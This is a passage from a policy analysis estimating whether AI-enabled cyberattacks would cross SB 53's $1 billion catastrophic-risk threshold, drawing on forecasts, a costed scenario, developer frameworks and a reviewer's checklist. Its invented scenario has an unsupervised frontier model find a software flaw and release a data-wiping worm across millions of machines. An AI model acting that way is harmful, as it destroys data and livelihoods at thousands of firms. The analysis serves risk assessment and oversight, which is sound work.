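Halstead and Righetti provide the most useful forecast. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. They asked respondents to estimate the chance that at least one data-destroying worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, first assuming no further progress in AI and then under a specific condition.

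Respondents had to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop elite exploits, and that anyone could download the model, which had no safeguards. Under these assumptions, the median expert put the chance at 41 percent, 3.5 times the baseline, and the median superforecaster at 15 percent, three times the baseline. The baselines were therefore about 12 and 5 percent.

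The experts' forecasts imply that AI would multiply the risk, measured as a rate, by about four, and the superforecasters' imply a factor of about three. Doubling both attacks and damage in the table above has a similar effect. But the survey covered only worms, and NotPetya is the only worm among the three clear cases under the middle reading. If AI multiplied only that third of the baseline rate by three or four, the annual chance would be 43 to 49 percent. Applying the same factors to every kind of attack would give 63 to 74 percent.

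Respondents' estimates of how much AI would increase damage are more believable than their estimates of total damage. Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for all worms implausible, since it is roughly ten times what they infer from history. They count two worms that caused more than $1 billion in damage since 2009, which implies about a 13 percent chance of such a worm per year, but one of the two, WannaCry, may not have passed $1 billion.

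The survey includes no estimate of how likely the condition is to be met in a given year. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach that level in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Halstead and Righetti say both dates now look conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. They judged that AI had not yet met the condition, since nobody had released such a model without strong cyber safeguards.

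Other forecasts are narrower. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a government-backed attack that used AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The final forecast was 4 percent, and that didn't happen either. RAND's question has no billion-dollar threshold and excludes criminals. Neither result is much evidence of the forecasters' accuracy, since even an event with a 4 percent chance should not occur in 24 cases out of 25.

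GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to cut off about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of the largest grid cyberattack so far. If damage grows in proportion to the number of people affected, a $1 billion attack would have to cut off about 1 million people for a week, still around 100 times the largest disruption on record. The study found no single technical step where AI's help would make the $100 billion attack possible. The main constraint appears to be the attackers' capacity to run the whole operation, so a model that is only good at writing exploits would add less to the risk of grid attacks than to the risk of worms.

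### Pricing an invented attack on shared software

Suppose 4 million computers at thousands of firms run the same remote-support program. A user tells a frontier model to spread malware as widely as it can, then leaves the model running. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in the program, writes a worm that wipes data without demanding a ransom, and releases it. All the infections come from one release, so they should count as a single incident.

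The estimate needs four inputs, one of which is the share of machines infected. Lloyd's assumed that the ransomware in its scenario would infect 10 to 20 percent of the computers at most companies it entered. Some companies would escape altogether, so the low, middle and high cases here use guesses of 5, 10 and 25 percent of all 4 million machines.

The low repair cost, $350 per computer, is Lloyd's clean-up cost as Halstead and Righetti report it. The middle and high repair costs, $1,600 and $3,400, come from Maersk's losses. The low figure for lost profit and extra expense is $1,700 per computer, which is Lloyd's $50 billion for lost productivity and consumption divided by 30 million computers. The middle and high figures, $2,700 and $4,500, are Maersk's loss of $6,100 per computer minus repair costs of $3,400 and $1,600 respectively.

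The calculation expresses the losses of suppliers, customers and the public as a percentage of the victims' own losses. Lloyd's scenarios imply about 45 percent. The high figure of 100 percent is close to the JLR case, in which other organizations lost almost as much as JLR itself. The low figure is a guess.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infected computers | 200,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
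| Repair cost per computer | $350 | $1,600 | $3,400 |
| Lost profit and extra expense per computer | $1,700 | $2,700 | $4,500 |
| Other people's losses, as a share of victims' losses | 20% | 45% | 100% |
| **Narrow total** | **$70 million** | **$640 million** | **$3.4 billion** |
| **Middle total** | **$410 million** | **$1.72 billion** | **$7.9 billion** |
| **Broad total** | **$492 million** | **$2.49 billion** | **$15.8 billion** |

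Under every reading, the attack stays below the threshold with the low inputs and exceeds it with the high inputs. Neither column is likely, because each requires every input to be extreme in the same direction. A fairer method is to give each input a 25 percent chance of its low value, 50 percent of its middle value and 25 percent of its high value, then add up the probabilities of the combinations that exceed $1 billion. If the inputs are independent, the attack has a 31 percent chance of exceeding the threshold under the narrow reading, 81 percent under the middle reading and 93 percent under the broad reading.

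Damage per infection from other sources gives a rough check on the broad middle estimate of $2.49 billion. Lloyd's mildest scenario works out to about $2,800 per infected computer, including indirect losses, or $1.1 billion for 400,000 computers. Halstead and Righetti use $17,000 per infection for NotPetya, which would make the total $6.8 billion. The middle estimate falls between these two totals. The NotPetya figure is weak because the number of infections comes from one anonymous expert, and because the $10 billion in damage and 664,000 infections in Halstead and Righetti's own table work out to about $15,000 per infection, not $17,000.

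All these totals grow in proportion to the number of infected machines. Real costs would probably grow more slowly, since technicians can reuse repair methods. This difference matters most for the high column.

SB 53's other conditions reduce the probabilities further. The user chose the goal but didn't supervise the model, and a court could treat that choice as meaningful human intervention. If there is a 60 percent chance that the attack counts as unsupervised and a 90 percent chance that the model's contribution counts as material, multiplying the two gives a 54 percent chance that both conditions are met.

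| Reading | Chance that damage exceeds $1 billion | Chance that the attack also meets both conditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 31% | 17% |
| Middle | 81% | 44% |
| Broad | 93% | 50% |

These probabilities assume that the attack happens. If such an attack had a 5 percent chance of happening in the next year, the annual chance of a qualifying billion-dollar incident of this type would be about 2.2 percent under the middle reading.

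The contribution condition also requires comparing the attack with what would have happened without the model. Suppose the same user could have infected 180,000 of the 400,000 computers with older malware. The model's uplift is then 220,000 infections, worth $946 million under the middle reading with the middle inputs. The whole loss of $1.72 billion passes the threshold, but the uplift alone doesn't. Even if the whole loss counts toward the threshold, the $946 million is good evidence that the model's contribution was material.

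### How developers apply the figure to cyber risk

SB 53 doesn't require developers to make a calculation like this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In practice, they mostly measure what a model can do rather than estimate whether the damage would reach the dollar figure in the definition of catastrophic risk.

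The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were using in January 2026. None is a dollar amount. Most concern whether a model gives significant help to unskilled attackers or can carry out a whole attack by itself. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" and Meta to "widespread economic damage", but neither says how much harm or damage would meet its threshold.

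The Forum, an industry body, reasonably argues that risk thresholds measure the right thing, but that estimates of future harm are too uncertain to apply reliably, whereas a developer can test a model's abilities. Capability thresholds also have problems. The Forum acknowledges that developers haven't agreed on what "significant" help means, and it leaves open how to treat help that enables many novices compared with help that lets one attacker cause a very large incident. That distinction is essential for SB 53, because many small attacks don't amount to a single catastrophe.

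xAI's frameworks show how the dollar figure can come and go. In August 2025, xAI (2025) gave particular attention to requests that could foreseeably lead to a cyberterrorist attack on infrastructure, or the use of a weapon of mass destruction, that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. In the December version, xAI (2025) quoted SB 53's definition in full. That version set a numerical limit on how often models could answer restricted biology and chemistry questions, but no limit for cyberattacks. The company relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside tests had put their hacking below the level of a human professional.

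The current version took effect on June 30, 2026, and contains no dollar figure. In it, xAI (2026) says that its models can now give attackers meaningful help, and that it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It doesn't publish these estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether they put the damage from a cyberattack above or below $1 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance framework separate from an older voluntary policy. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyber offense through tiers of model capability, but its August 2026 risk report left cyberattacks out of the main threat models. The blogger thezvi called this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and understood the argument to be that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own. That may be right if catastrophe means mass death, but it is hard to defend for a $1 billion threshold that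 several attacks passed without AI.

OpenAI warns that its older framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its compliance framework, so readers need to check which one an assessment follows before comparing it with the statute.

The first public dispute over SB 53 and cyber risk also concerned a capability rating. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a company could break the law by omitting required safeguards even if no plausible attack would cost $1 billion.

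Developers could connect the two kinds of threshold without replacing their capability tests. The Forum already recommends that they write detailed threat scenarios that include an "estimated impact". A developer could publish that impact as a range, along with the counts, unit costs and interpretation of "damage" it used, and state which test results would change the inputs.

### A reviewer's checklist

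The table lists the errors most likely to move an estimate across the threshold. Most of the examples use the invented attack with its middle inputs.

| Error | Sign to look for | How much it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing readings | The total includes customers' losses, but the estimate calls it property damage or compares it with a narrow total for another attack | The same attack costs $640 million under the narrow reading and $2.49 billion under the broad one |
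| Comparing a yearly total with a single-incident figure | The words "annual" or "expected" appear next to the $1 billion, with no loss for any one attack | A thousand unrelated $2 million attacks cost $2 billion, and none passes |
| Using a unit cost without a source | A round cost per machine or record has no named company, study or year behind it | At $350 to $17,000 per machine, 400,000 infections cost between $140 million and $6.8 billion |
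| Treating an insured loss as the total | The figure comes from insurers, and no line adds deductibles, losses above policy limits or uninsured victims | If insurers paid 30 percent of the $1.72 billion middle total, their figure would be $516 million |
| Crediting AI with the whole loss | The estimate has no figure for the same attack without AI | The whole loss is $1.72 billion under the middle reading, but AI's uplift is $946 million |
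| Adding separate attacks together | The estimate counts victims but names no release, run or update that connects them | Two unrelated worms that each infected half the machines would cost $860 million each under the middle reading |
| Using a capability rating as a loss estimate | The assessment goes from a test score to "catastrophic" without counting victims or costs | The same model could cause any of the totals from $70 million to $15.8 billion |

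A reviewer who finds one of these errors should correct it and recalculate before rejecting the estimate. If the corrected total stays on the same side of $1 billion, the error doesn't affect the conclusion about damage. If the total moves to the other side, the estimator needs better evidence for the corrected input.
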